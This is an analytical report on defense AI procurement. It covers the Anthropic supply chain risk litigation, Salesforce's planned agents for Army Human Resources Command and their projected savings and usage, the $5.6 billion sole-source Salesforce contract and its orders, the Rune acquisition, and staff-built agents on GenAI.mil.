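The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over military uses of AI rather than administrative work such as handling personnel files. Anthropic's terms barred national security customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept such a term, but Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology in its summary of the later appeals opinion.

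On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The government generally uses that label for suppliers that could expose it to spying or sabotage. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from hiring the company as a subcontractor.

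The exclusion applies to Anthropic as a supplier, whatever the task. Summarizing a soldier's case or finding a rule about awards would not break either of Anthropic's prohibitions, but HRC still cannot use Claude for these tasks.

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a guide for contractors by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that a federal court in California heard the challenge to the designation made under section 3252, a procurement law. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge to the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

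The California case also covered wider orders requiring all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banning defense contractors from any business with the company, even outside their military work. Taken literally, the ban on contractors would have forced Salesforce to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The court temporarily blocked the orders in the spring. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reported that the government had acknowledged in that case that defense contractors could still use Anthropic commercially. This helps explain how Salesforce could switch Claude off for the military and announce Claudeforce in the same month.

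Anthropic won its California case in late August. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reported that the judge, Rita Lin, found the designation was "unlawful retaliation". The government had submitted records to justify its actions, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described them as "slim".

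Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, which had supported the Pentagon's side, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the judge had overlooked a practical problem. He argued that the military cannot be sure AI it depends on will be available when needed if the supplier controls which lawful uses to allow. That is a fair reason to prefer another supplier, but it is harder to see why it would justify a label meant for spies and saboteurs when the department could have stopped buying from the company.

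The appeals court nonetheless ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors as a national security risk under the 2018 law. It reasoned that weighing the dangers of new technology is the defense secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

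That reasoning could apply to any AI company, since all AI models are new technology with dangers to weigh. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the decision widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their standing. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its concern is reasonable. A contractor like Salesforce, which builds on other companies' models, now has to consider whether the department might exclude another of those models.

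The two rulings do not conflict because they concern separate designations. The September ruling matters more for Salesforce's military customers because it leaves in force the designation that covers the department's systems and those contractors run for it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

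The full D.C. Circuit appears not to have ruled yet on the request to hear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years are weak evidence for that prediction, and full appeals courts grant few such requests.

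A win for Anthropic could remove the legal bar, but it would not by itself put Claude into HRC's agents. The department could still choose other models, and Salesforce's executives tied the use of their switch to a change in the department's position.

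## The first user, Army Human Resources Command

Human Resources Command (HRC), at Fort Knox in Kentucky, makes many of the decisions that shape an Army career. It chooses soldiers' next assignments, runs selection boards, and keeps soldiers' records long after they leave the service. Other offices carry out many of its decisions. When HRC decides to move a soldier, for example, the personnel office on the soldier's base processes the orders, according to the command's chief of staff, quoted in *HRC continues transformation efforts; installs first-ever Army Civilian into leadership position* (Costello, 2026).

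The most detailed public figures on the workload come from a briefing by U.S. Army Human Resources Command (2020). That fiscal year, the command reassigned about 106,000 active-duty soldiers, held 101 selection boards, handled 18,480 disability cases and made 1,609 notifications to next of kin. Its career managers dealt with soldiers about 8,300 times a day. Career managers for officers were responsible for 280 people each on average, while the sergeants who did the same job for enlisted soldiers were responsible for 2,500 each, so enlisted soldiers have more reason than officers to want another place to ask simple questions.

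The briefing put the workforce at 3,710, including 1,025 contractors. That total is close to the "more than 3,000" analysts and HR professionals Salesforce says the agents will assist.

Counts of the people HRC serves vary much more. Salesforce's figure is 9.2 million soldiers, veterans and family members. HRC's own total in 2020 was 6.4 million, three quarters of them veterans, and it did not list families. *Army Human Resources Command moves into future with HRC 2030 initiative* (McClure, 2023) gives "more than 4 million" including families, which is fewer than the veterans alone in 2020. The three figures cannot all measure the same thing. They all seem to cover people who could ask HRC for help, and far fewer do. HRC opens 600,000 cases a year, or about one for every 15 people in Salesforce's count.

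Many of these people's requests are for paperwork. *Army Human Resources Command Veterans Inquiry Branch is veterans’ S1* (Bock, 2023) lists requests for copies of service records, changes of name or date of birth, statements of retirement points, and documents for home loans backed by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Salesforce wrote in August that a veteran with a benefits claim should not have to wait days for a callback. But if the claim is with the VA, HRC can only supply the records, and answering the veteran faster will not speed up the VA's decision.

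### The Digital Front Door

HRC's staff receive and work on these requests in the Digital Front Door, which Salesforce consultants built. Before that, according to the company, analysts had to move between disconnected older systems to answer a case. Salesforce has not named those systems, but HRC's 2020 briefing counted 180 personnel applications in its data center.

The work began with the call center. Salesforce reported in January that it had finished rebuilding HRC's main service center four months early and more than a million dollars under budget. Major General Hope Rampy, who commands HRC, wanted the rebuild partly so that staff could trace a request through the whole command.

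In the case of the soldier with the missing award, the service center might take the call, a records clerk might look for the award order, and a third office might decide whether it counts. If each uses a different system, whoever answers the soldier's second call may not know where the problem is stuck. With a single case record, any of them can look it up. That shared record is a large part of the Digital Front Door's value, and it does not require an AI agent.

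The Army's main system for personnel and pay is the Integrated Personnel and Pay System – Army (IPPS-A), so Salesforce overstates the Digital Front Door's role when it calls it "the Army's core HR engine". Valentine (2026) reports in *A New Digital Frontline* that IPPS-A replaced more than 200 older systems across the active Army, the Reserve and the National Guard. IPPS-A also has its own case software. U.S. Army Reserve Command's *Customer Relationship Management (CRM) Guidance for Human Resources (HR) Professionals* describes a portal where users can read common questions, open a case and follow its progress at any hour.

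So a soldier may have two places to open a case about the same problem. A case system mainly records what people asked and what staff did about it, while much of the information needed for an answer is probably in IPPS-A or in the Army's separate archive of personnel documents. Neither HRC nor Salesforce has said publicly which of these the agents will be able to read. An agent with access only to case histories and policy could explain how to correct a missing award but could not confirm that the award was missing.

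### What the agents would do and what stays with staff

The agents have four planned tasks: answering routine questions and finding policy for people who contact HRC, and summarizing and routing cases for its analysts.

The Army has described a similar aim without mentioning Salesforce. Nieves (2026), in *Army Human Resources continuous transformation*, wrote in March that the Army was using AI to automate "routine HR actions and inquiries" so that staff could take on harder cases. Automating actions could mean changing records as well as explaining them, but Salesforce's August list for HRC mostly covers inquiries.

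HRC's specialists are supposed to keep making decisions on benefits and other sensitive matters. Salesforce wrote in August that complex matters "can still be routed" to them, which does not guarantee that they will be. In January, the company had described self-service tools that would handle "questions and cases without human intervention". The August wording is more cautious, though it may well describe the same software.

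Leaving the decision to a specialist protects people only if their case reaches one. HRC handles claims for combat-related special compensation, a payment to military retirees with disabilities from combat or similar duty, and it processed 5,736 of them in fiscal 2020. A retiree might ask the agent whether an old back injury would qualify. The question looks routine because the rules are public and the retiree has not yet applied for anything. If the agent wrongly answers no and the retiree gives up, no specialist reviews the case and the retiree misses out on the money.

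A lot depends on when the agent hands a conversation to a person, and HRC has not published its rules. In the commercial product, a handover can happen when the user asks for a human or when the model classifies the conversation as complex or sensitive. HRC could add fixed rules, such as sending every question about disability pay or a soldier's death to a person, however simple it seems. Fixed rules are more predictable than the model's classification, since a model that misinterprets a question may also misclassify how serious it is.

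HRC could also require the agent to hand a request over to a staff member whenever the answer is no. Major General Thomas Drew, Rampy's predecessor, said that HRC would contact soldiers for a one-on-one conversation if it could not meet their requests, McClure reported. An agent that turned down requests with no follow-up call from staff would break that promise.

Salesforce expects the agent's summaries to eliminate the need for front-line analysts to read long case histories. An analyst who relied on a summary would still have the authority to decide, but would base the decision on the agent's account of the file. If the summary left out a letter from three years earlier that supported the soldier's claim, the analyst would have little reason to look for it. Such an omission hardly matters for a change of address, but an analyst making a benefits decision ought to read the file anyway,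 so the summaries save the least time on the cases that take longest to read.

Routing is the safest of the four tasks. A case sent to the wrong desk is delayed, but the people there will probably notice and send it on.

### The $6 million saving

Salesforce expects the Digital Front Door to save $6 million a year without any agents. That is $10 for each of HRC's 600,000 cases, or about $2,000 for each staff member.

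This claim is modest and believable. If an hour of staff time costs the Army $50 (an illustrative figure), $10 pays for 12 minutes. An analyst could plausibly save that much time by not having to search several systems. The claim could hold even with less time saved, because part of the $6 million is supposed to come from shutting down old systems.

Salesforce has not published the calculation, however, and its release does not compare the saving with the cost of running the Digital Front Door. If the system costs more than $6 million a year, the Army could achieve the full projected saving and still spend more than it did before, though better service might justify the extra spending.

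Any estimate of what the agents might add is rough. If a summary saved five minutes on each of 600,000 cases, HRC would gain 50,000 hours a year, worth $2.5 million at the same assumed rate. That is the working time of about 28 people, or 1% of the staff.

Many cases probably have no long history to summarize. Riis (2021), in *Army Service Center assists veterans, retirees, families with human resource inquiries*, reported that HRC's service center resolved 75% of inquiries at the first contact. If summaries helped only with the remaining quarter, saving five minutes on each would be worth about $625,000 a year. But those cases have long files, and a good summary might save half an hour on each, which would be worth $3.75 million a year. HRC could narrow this range quickly by timing a few dozen analysts with and without summaries.

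### Fifty-five million conversations a month

Salesforce's case figures are consistent with each other, since 600,000 a year is about 1,640 a day, counting weekends, which fits "more than 1,500". The annual total is also close to an Army figure. Riis reported that the service center answered more than 600,000 calls, emails and visits a year, although these may not be quite the same as cases.

The projection of 55 million agent conversations a month is on another scale. The table compares it with other counts of HRC's work.

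| Compared with | Source | 55 million a month would be |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million people served | Salesforce | 6 per person |
| 1.3 million serving soldiers, including the Guard and Reserve | McClure | 42 per soldier |
| 600,000 cases a year | Salesforce | 1,100 per case |
| 600,000 calls, emails and visits a year, as of 2021 | Riis | 1,100 per contact |
| 8,300 daily dealings with career managers, as of 2020 | U.S. Army Human Resources Command | About 300 per contact |

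The agents would start about 21 new conversations every second, day and night. That averages six a month for each of the 9.2 million people, but most of them are not serving soldiers, and someone who left the Army decades ago is unlikely to have a personnel question every five days. If serving soldiers accounted for all the traffic, each would have to consult the agent more than once a day.

These comparisons make it very hard to believe that HRC already has 55 million conversations a month, as Salesforce's Kendall Collins told reporters. In the Army's figures from 2020 and 2021, the service center and the career managers together had about 225,000 contacts a month. Those figures leave out some email and all visits to the website, but the missing contacts would have to make up more than 99% of the total to reach 55 million.

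The projection could still come true if "conversation", which Salesforce did not define, is meant loosely. If the company is counting single messages, and a typical exchange has ten of them, the total falls to 5.5 million exchanges a month, which is still 110 for each case. If it is counting page views or automatic notices, the real number of conversations would be even lower. Someone may also have written "month" instead of "year", though there is no evidence of this. Six conversations per person per year would be high but imaginable for a popular service.

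Otherwise, people would have to use HRC very differently. The Army tells soldiers to ask their own unit's personnel office before they contact the service center. Many might skip that step if they could get an answer on a phone in ten seconds, and some would ask things they now look up on a website or never ask at all. This could multiply HRC's traffic several times over, but people would have to contact HRC close to daily to multiply it by hundreds.

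A chatbot at another Army help desk has had far less use so far. Deegan (2026), in *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration*, described an AI chatbot for users of the Army's budget and supply software. It opened on the first of three systems in January 2026 and on the other two by April. By the end of June it had recorded about 6,800 interactions, or a little over 1,000 a month. The comparison is loose because it presumably has far fewer potential users than HRC, but any reasonable adjustment for that would still leave an enormous gap.

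The agents could be useful to HRC with far fewer than 55 million conversations a month. At that volume, if even 1% of conversations contained a wrong answer, there would be 550,000 such conversations a month, nearly as many as the cases HRC now handles in a year.

### Why HRC might want the agents anyway

The best argument for the agents is that they can answer questions outside office hours. In 2023 the phone line for veterans was open from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Bock, which is 50 of the 168 hours in a week. Those hours suit a retiree in Ohio, but for someone in South Korea the line opens at 9 or 10 at night, depending on the season, and closes at 7 or 8 in the morning.

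People can already send an email at any hour, and IPPS-A users can open a case. An agent would add a timely answer to the specific question. A case number doesn't help a soldier who needs to know which form to bring to an appointment the next morning. But someone who needs an official record corrected would usually still have to wait for the office to open.

Veterans may have the most to gain from the agents, since they no longer have a unit personnel office to go to. But the call center is still essential for veterans and older family members, according to MeriTalk, and people who prefer to phone may not use a chat window on a website. Salesforce said in January that people could use the self-service tools "in the channel of their choice". If that includes the telephone, the agents could help many more veterans and family members.

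HRC was moving toward self-service before the August announcement. Task & Purpose's *Army wants a QR code system to replace the paperwork* (2025) described a plan to let soldiers check in at a new base by scanning a code, and quoted a colonel who said HRC was trying to "maximize what we call self-service". Checking in suits self-service because every soldier does much the same thing. Questions about an unusual career are harder to handle through self-service, and an agent that can discuss the details has an advantage over a web form, as long as it gets them right.

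The summaries could also help callers whose cases have passed through several offices, who often have to explain them from the beginning each time. An analyst who has read even an imperfect summary could begin with a more informed question.

### Measuring whether they work

HRC would first need to know how often the agents are right. Its specialists could grade a random sample of conversations against the rules and the soldier's record, including conversations that ended without a complaint or a handover. Rampy wants to ask soldiers how they felt about the service as well as how long it took. That is sensible, but HRC would still need the grading, because a soldier may be pleased with a quick, polite answer without knowing it is wrong.

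Time to resolution is easier to measure, and HRC has tracked it before. Its 2020 briefing reported that disability cases took about 430 days in fiscal 2018 and 220 the year after. To evaluate the agents, HRC should compare cases of the same kind. If the agents take over the easy questions, the average case left for the analysts will be harder and take longer, so the analysts could appear to be doing worse even if the service as a whole has improved.

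The budget and supply help desk published targets that included cutting both the number of requests and the time to resolve them by at least 20%. Deegan reported that on the first system to get the chatbot, average resolution time fell from 1 business day in January to 0.71 by March. The drop is encouraging, but the data cover about two months on one system, with no comparison group and no figure for how many answers were correct. HRC has published no targets for its agents.

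Tracking reopened cases would help HRC catch fast answers that did not solve the problem. HRC could count the people who return about the same issue within, say, 60 days, even if the system files it as a new case. The 75% first-contact rate from 2021 is a useful baseline, but an agent could raise it just by closing conversations sooner.

Handovers are the hardest of these to interpret. A low handover rate might mean the agents are answering well, or that people cannot get past them. It would help to know how many people asked for a human, how many reached one and how long they waited, with separate figures for nights and weekends.

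As of early December 2026, neither the Army nor Salesforce appears to have published any of these measures for HRC, or any other results from the agents.

If the agents are still not in service, HRC can still collect baseline figures. The Digital Front Door is also new and should shorten cases even without AI. Unless HRC records how its staff perform with that system alone, it will struggle to tell later how much of any improvement came from the agents.

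## The $5.6 billion contract and what has been ordered under it

HRC buys its Salesforce software through a contract that any part of the Defense Department can use. The $5.6 billion figure often cited in news reports is the most the department may order under the contract by 2035. By late April 2026 the department had committed about $117 million, or 2% of that amount. None of the published order descriptions mentions AI agents.

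### From an Army license to a department-wide contract

Army offices bought Salesforce software through separate orders until July 2025, when the Army combined them in an enterprise license agreement worth up to $99.7 million over five years. Such an agreement lets a whole organization buy a company's software on common terms. Christ (2025) reported in *PEO Enterprise awards Army-wide ELA for CRM software*, an article on the Army's site, that any command could buy licenses at rates the Army had already negotiated. Bill Hepworth, who led the office responsible, said program managers used to have to predict how much software they would need the next year and commit the money upfront. Now they could buy licenses as needed and drop the ones they no longer used.

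The Army committed only $9.1 million when it made the award. The total had reached $16.6 million by late August 2025, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25C0037* (2025), a commercial copy of the federal contract record.

Other parts of the department soon asked about the agreement, so the Army negotiated a larger one with Computable Insights, the Salesforce subsidiary that handles its national security contracts, as described in Washington Technology's *Veteran-owned business protests Army’s $5.5B sole-source Salesforce contract*. The new contract, for which the Army received one bid, was announced on January 26, 2026, and replaced the old one after six months. It is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, which sets the terms and leaves the quantities to later orders. Its ceiling is $5,644,302,996 and its end date is June 26, 2035, according to the Pentagon's notice, reprinted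 in EnvZone's *Computable Insights Lands $5.64B Defense Contract for Salesforce Enterprise* (2026).

The new ceiling is 57 times the old one. The contract lasts twice as long, and if the whole department needed four times as much Salesforce software as the Army (an illustrative guess), those two changes together would account for an eightfold increase. The new contract also covers more consulting and setup work. The rest must be room for growth. The U.S. Army's *FAR Part 6 Justification and Approval*, the written case for the purchase, cites "anticipated growth and scalability needs."

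### Why the ceiling is not a sum spent

The $5.6 billion ceiling does not commit the department to buy anything. An office that wants the software places an order stating what it is buying, for how long and at what fixed price. The government then obligates (legally commits) the money, sometimes in installments, and pays later.

*W519TC26DA009* (2026), HigherGov's page on the new contract, gives the amount obligated as $105.9 million in one place and $81.5 million in another. The lower figure is correct. The higher figure is the value of signed orders, including $24.4 million of an Air Force order that the government had not yet obligated. Both totals are out of date because they omit most of the orders placed in March and April.

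Salesforce told investors in January that it expected the contract to affect its finances only as orders came in. Even if the department ordered the full $5.6 billion over nearly a decade, the total would be about half of Salesforce's revenue for the three months to October 2026.

### The Army's case for buying without competition

Federal agencies must normally let companies compete for contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, makes an exception when only one responsible supplier can meet the need. The Army relied on that exception, according to HigherGov's copy of the Army's public notice, *Salesforce Software Licenses and Services*.

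The department wanted software to automate workflows, manage business processes and build applications. In its justification, the Army argued that only Salesforce could supply its proprietary platform, on which staff can build applications with little programming. The Army also wanted a single package that included both the platform and expert help to set it up. It acknowledged that other companies resell Salesforce's products but said they did not offer that combination, according to Washington Technology.

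The Army's other main argument was that the expense and disruption of leaving Salesforce would harm recruiting and military readiness. Salesforce was already in use across the Army and other parts of the department, and the Army's recruiting system was the biggest user under the 2025 agreement. The Army said that moving to another platform would take years and that it would have to run two systems in the meantime.

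That argument is strong for the recruiting system, where a failed migration could leave recruiters without applicants' records, but much weaker for an office that has never used Salesforce and has nothing to migrate. The platform is proprietary, as the Army says, but that is a weak justification because every software company is the only original source of its own product. Companies such as ServiceNow and Oracle also sell software for automating office work. A competition would have let the Army find out whether one of them could do the job as well for less.

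The Army's justification covers renewals, maintenance and related services for the whole department, so offices no longer have to write a separate one for each renewal. But an office still needs its own justification for new licenses that fall outside the original ceiling and have not been put up for competition before. Agents could come under that rule because they are a new product for most of these offices, but the public documents do not make clear whether they do.

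### The protest by TurboVets

On February 4, 2026, TurboVets, a small veteran-owned company in Texas, filed a protest against the award with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that hears disputes over federal contracts. TurboVets argued that it could provide comparable software and services, and that the Army should have let it submit a proposal. GAO had until May 15 to decide.

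TurboVets withdrew the protest the same month without giving a reason. GAO's rules do not require one, and the company did not respond to requests for comment, according to Washington Technology's *Small business drops challenge to $5.5B Salesforce sole-source contract*.

The withdrawal removed the only known challenge to the contract, and the department could keep placing orders. GAO's *Turbovets Inc. (W519TC-26-D-A009)* (2026) lists the outcome as "Withdrawn", so GAO never ruled on whether the Army's reasons were good enough. TurboVets may have expected to lose, but a small company might also drop a good case because it could not afford lawyers or did not want to antagonize a potential customer.

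No public evidence shows that TurboVets could have done the work, and replacing software across the department would be a huge job for a small business. But the Army's reasons for skipping a competition may have been weak even if Salesforce would easily have won it.

### One agreement and one supplier

The main arguments for a single agreement are price and speed. A large buyer can negotiate better rates than dozens of offices buying separately, and central tracking can show who is paying for unused licenses. Salesforce says the contract will cut the time needed to buy its products "from months to days". Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, also cited faster purchasing as a benefit.

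The new contract also lets the military buy directly from Salesforce instead of through a reseller. In 2023 the Air Force spent $24.2 million on Salesforce software through the reseller Carahsoft, according to Sweetspot's *Salesforce follow on FOE* (2023), which summarizes the official justification. The Air Force limited competition for that purchase too, saying that only Carahsoft could deliver in time and that a delay could disrupt personnel services for more than 675,000 airmen.

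The single agreement may still reduce what competition there was. Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) predicted far fewer opportunities for the dozens of companies, including Carahsoft, that resell Salesforce's products or help customers set them up. Salesforce sets the underlying price, so resellers can compete only on their own margins and services, but that competition can save a customer some money. Neither the Army nor Salesforce appears to have published an estimate of what the agreement saves, so it is hard to tell whether the better rates make up for the lost competition.

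In April 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers ordered the second phase of a "digital assistant" for the staff who manage its regulatory work. It did not hold a competition, because the software was proprietary and Salesforce's subsidiary had done the first phase, according to Govly's *Award for USACE Regulatory Project Manager Digital Assistant Phase 2* (2026). This is sensible for one project, since a new supplier would have to start again. But each project built on the platform makes it easier to justify the next purchase without competition, which tends to increase the whole department's dependence on one supplier.

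Agents would probably increase dependence on Salesforce. An office could take its records elsewhere fairly easily if they stayed in their original databases, as Salesforce's "zero copy" design allows. Moving the agents' instructions, actions and scripts would be harder because they are written for Salesforce's software. The office would have to rebuild and retest them on another platform.

In December 2025 Peter Lington, who runs Salesforce's business with the department, praised the department's preference for modular, open technology, saying it "gets the department out of proprietary systems", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Salesforce lands $5.6B Army contract for data analytics, cloud capabilities*. A month later the Army justified the contract partly by saying that Salesforce's platform was proprietary.

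The contract has a five-year ordering period and an option for five more years. The Army could use that option to bargain over price, but only if it could realistically switch to another supplier. The single agreement makes good sense for offices that already use Salesforce. An office choosing its first system, or its first agents, would do better to compare a few suppliers before it has anything to migrate.

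### What the department has ordered

HigherGov has separate pages for seven orders, with $116.5 million obligated by late April 2026. The totals on its main contract page imply one more order of about $0.9 million.

| Order | Obligated | Period | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force and Space Force | $74.1 million | February 2026 to February 2027 | Underlying software, with agents in a pilot |
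| Army recruiting | $16.0 million | March to June 2026 | Underlying software and services |
| HRC customer service | $9.1 million | March 2026 to March 2027 | Move to Salesforce's platform, with agents to follow |
| Project ARIA, sponsored by the Army's chief of staff | $6.5 million | February 2026 to February 2027 | Software and services, with no public detail on agents |
| Army Corps of Engineers | $5.4 million | April 2026 to March 2027 | "Digital assistant" for regulatory work |
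| Army licenses and support | $4.6 million | March to April 2026 | Underlying software and services |
| Smaller Army order | $0.8 million | March 2026 to March 2027, with options to 2031 | Software and services |

To reach the $5.6 billion ceiling by 2035, the department would have to order about $600 million a year on average. If it repeated these seven orders every year at the same cost, it would spend about $1.1 billion over the life of the contract, or a fifth of the ceiling. That estimate could be too low, because one of the orders covered only one month and another only three. Extending those two to a full year and counting the Air Force order at its full value would bring the total to roughly $2.2 billion, still less than half the ceiling.

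The Corps of Engineers order is the one in the table most likely to be mistaken for an AI agent. HigherGov describes a "digital assistant" that will route projects, handle maps and different versions of data, follow conditional steps and fill in templates. Conventional software can do all of that, though the product may include a language model.

HRC is paying $9.1 million for a year's work to move its customer service to Salesforce, according to HigherGov. This is the first public figure to compare with the savings Salesforce projects there, since the company expects the Digital Front Door to save $6 million a year. HRC could recover the $9.1 million in about a year and a half if most of it is a one-time cost, but the system will cost more than it saves if HRC has to pay a similar amount every year.

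#### The Air Force license

In May 2026 Salesforce announced a $72 million license agreement with the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. The company described the agreement as an order under the $5.6 billion contract, so the $72 million counts toward that ceiling. The agreement is meant to replace separate software tools with one platform for personnel, recruiting and logistics.

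HigherGov's contract record lists a one-year Air Force order from February worth $98.5 million, of which $74.1 million has been obligated. This is probably the deal Salesforce announced in May, since the record describes it as consolidating the Air Force's Salesforce purchases. Nobody has publicly explained why the prices differ. If the May agreement was a separate order, the contract total would be up to $72 million higher.

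Washington Technology's *Air Force taps Salesforce’s Army contract for personnel modernization work* (2026) reported that the agreement would bring AI agents to the management of people and logistics. Salesforce wrote more cautiously that the Air Force had "pilot access" to Agentforce and was testing how agents might automate complex workflows and support decisions. It said the agreement would lay a foundation for "future AI deployments". The Air Force was therefore buying the underlying software for general use while still testing the agents.

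The pilot also began before Salesforce announced in August that its agents were authorized for sensitive unclassified data. Unless the Air Force had separate permission, its testers presumably had to use less sensitive data. That would make the pilot a poor guide to how the agents handle real personnel files.

#### Army recruiting

The Army's Accessions Information Environment is a system for recruiting soldiers, bringing them into the service and managing them afterwards. Salesforce says it is equipping a recruiting organization of 28,000 people with its customer records software, Slack, and MuleSoft, which connects separate computer systems. Recruiters can update an applicant's record on a mobile device at a school or job fair instead of waiting to return to the office.

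The March order was worth up to $22.7 million, and the Army had obligated $16.0 million of it, according to HigherGov. It covered three months of licenses and professional services. The Army presumably placed another order when this one ended in June, since recruiters would still have needed the system.

Salesforce does not mention agents in its account of the system, and it did not name a customer for the recruiting agents it proposed in August. Public evidence suggests that Army recruiters are using the underlying software without agents.

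#### The Air Force's vehicle fleet

The best-documented use of Missionforce is at the 441st Vehicle Support Chain Operations Squadron in Virginia. Its 85 people manage more than 84,000 vehicles, worth $13.5 billion, at nearly 400 locations. The squadron needed a new system because the old one was being retired and could go down for days at a time.

Bases now use the software to arrange transfers of vehicles and equipment, and Salesforce says it has supported more than 51,000 requests. Another application finds vehicles available for an unexpected need, such as supporting the president. Salesforce says that search used to take days and now takes minutes. The squadron has not published its own figures, but the claim is plausible if staff previously had to check several inventories by hand.

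These gains come mainly from putting scattered records in one place and making them quick to search, and none depends on an AI agent. When Salesforce announced the project in July, the squadron was still only exploring uses of AI. Some of the ordinary software was also unfinished, including an unreleased product for coordinating repairs and an incomplete tool for working out how many vehicles the budget would cover. Salesforce did not say which order paid for the squadron's software.

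### The purchase of Rune

On October 29, 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy Rune Technologies, a startup whose software helps military units plan their supplies near the front line. Salesforce did not disclose the price. The defense publication Resilience Media, citing two unnamed sources, reported it as $375 million in cash and shares (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce to buy military AI startup Rune for a reported $375m*). One of those sources said Rune was last valued at $134 million.

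Rune's software, TyrOS, uses AI to forecast what units will need and suggests how to distribute supplies and route transport. It can work with little or no network connection and update other systems when the connection returns. For example, a battalion that lost contact with headquarters could still estimate when it would run out of fuel and plan a delivery. Salesforce's agents run in the cloud, so a unit without a connection could not reach them.

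The Army and the Marine Corps already use TyrOS, according to Salesforce. In June the Army awarded Rune a separate $99 million contract, again after receiving only one bid. That figure may be a maximum, as the $99.7 million in Salesforce's 2025 agreement was. It is almost as much as the department is known to have obligated under the $5.6 billion contract by late April.

The purchase would take Salesforce's defense business beyond office work and headquarters planning into field logistics. In the December 2025 interview, Lington guessed that agents would first take on back-office work, such as a benefits case, and then logistics, such as deciding where to keep spare parts. Military operations would come last, where Lington wanted agents to work with people rather than act alone. Salesforce has not yet published any results from agents at HRC, the back-office case it has promoted most.

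Mistakes in field logistics are also harder to correct. HRC can fix a wrong answer about an award the next morning, but a unit that relied on a bad forecast could run out of fuel or ammunition before anyone noticed. As described, TyrOS makes forecasts and recommendations for people to act on, so a planner has a chance to catch mistakes. Salesforce has not said whether its agents could place orders or send trucks based on those forecasts.

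Salesforce says its defense business is growing 80% a year and has customers in all six branches of the military, but it gave no revenue figure. The reported price for the defense tech firm Rune is small compared with Salesforce's other recent deals. *Salesforce to buy defense tech firm Rune in military business push* (Coglianese, 2026) lists a $5.66 billion agreement to buy the marketing software company Braze, made a week earlier, and a $3.6 billion deal for Fin, which makes an AI agent platform.

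Salesforce expects to complete the purchase of Rune by the end of January 2027, subject to "customary conditions" (EconoTimes, *Salesforce Deal Would Add Rune’s Logistics Software for Military Units*, 2026).

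## The agents Pentagon staff build for themselves on GenAI.mil

Defense Department staff can build their own AI agents on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, without waiting for a Salesforce order. The portal opened in December 2025, and staff have been able to build agents on it since March 10, 2026. By mid-April they had built more than 103,000.

Pentagon staff build these agents with Agent Designer, a tool in the government version of Google's Gemini. They describe a task in ordinary language and get an agent without writing code. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the tool, suggested having agents draft notes for people to read before a meeting, list the action items from a call or write up a colleague for an award. *Launch of Agent Designer*, the announcement from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), was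 more ambitious. It said agents could work through multi-step tasks, draw on various data sources and go straight into use across a team.

### What the agents can do

Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found the tool more limited in practice. In *Improved but incomplete*, a May opinion piece in DefenseScoop, Schaeffer called it largely a "customizable chatbot builder". Users write instructions, upload reference documents and then chat with the result. Schaeffer's agent prepared a news brief every morning on the recovery of missing personnel but could not email it to Schaeffer or the team. Agents could use only public sources and uploaded files, and had no access to email or to SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Users could share an agent only by adding colleagues one at a time.

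This was one user's experience, and the portal has changed since. On June 26 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) began moving a library of more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto GenAI.mil. Staff should then need to find and upload fewer regulations themselves, but CDAO did not say whether the agents they build can search the library.

An agent like this could not check the record of the soldier with the missing award unless someone uploaded a copy.

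Most known uses are paperwork. An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports, which record lessons learned, and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Other agents write descriptions of images or analyze financial data.

At a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in July, instructors showed how to build an agent on a single document, such as the uniform rules or the newly updated fitness standards. Highland argued in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, an Air Force account of the event, that such an agent could give the same answer across the force, whereas supervisors in neighboring squadrons might now read the rules differently. That would work if everyone used the same agent, but if each squadron built its own, one might upload last year's fitness standards and another this year's, and the agents would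 still give different answers. The awkward sharing that Schaeffer described makes this more likely.

### How much use they get

By mid-April, staff had used the agents in more than 1.1 million sessions, according to the official cited by Breaking Defense. A session is one person using one agent once. The total works out to an average of about 11 sessions per agent since the launch. Staff were then running about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent.

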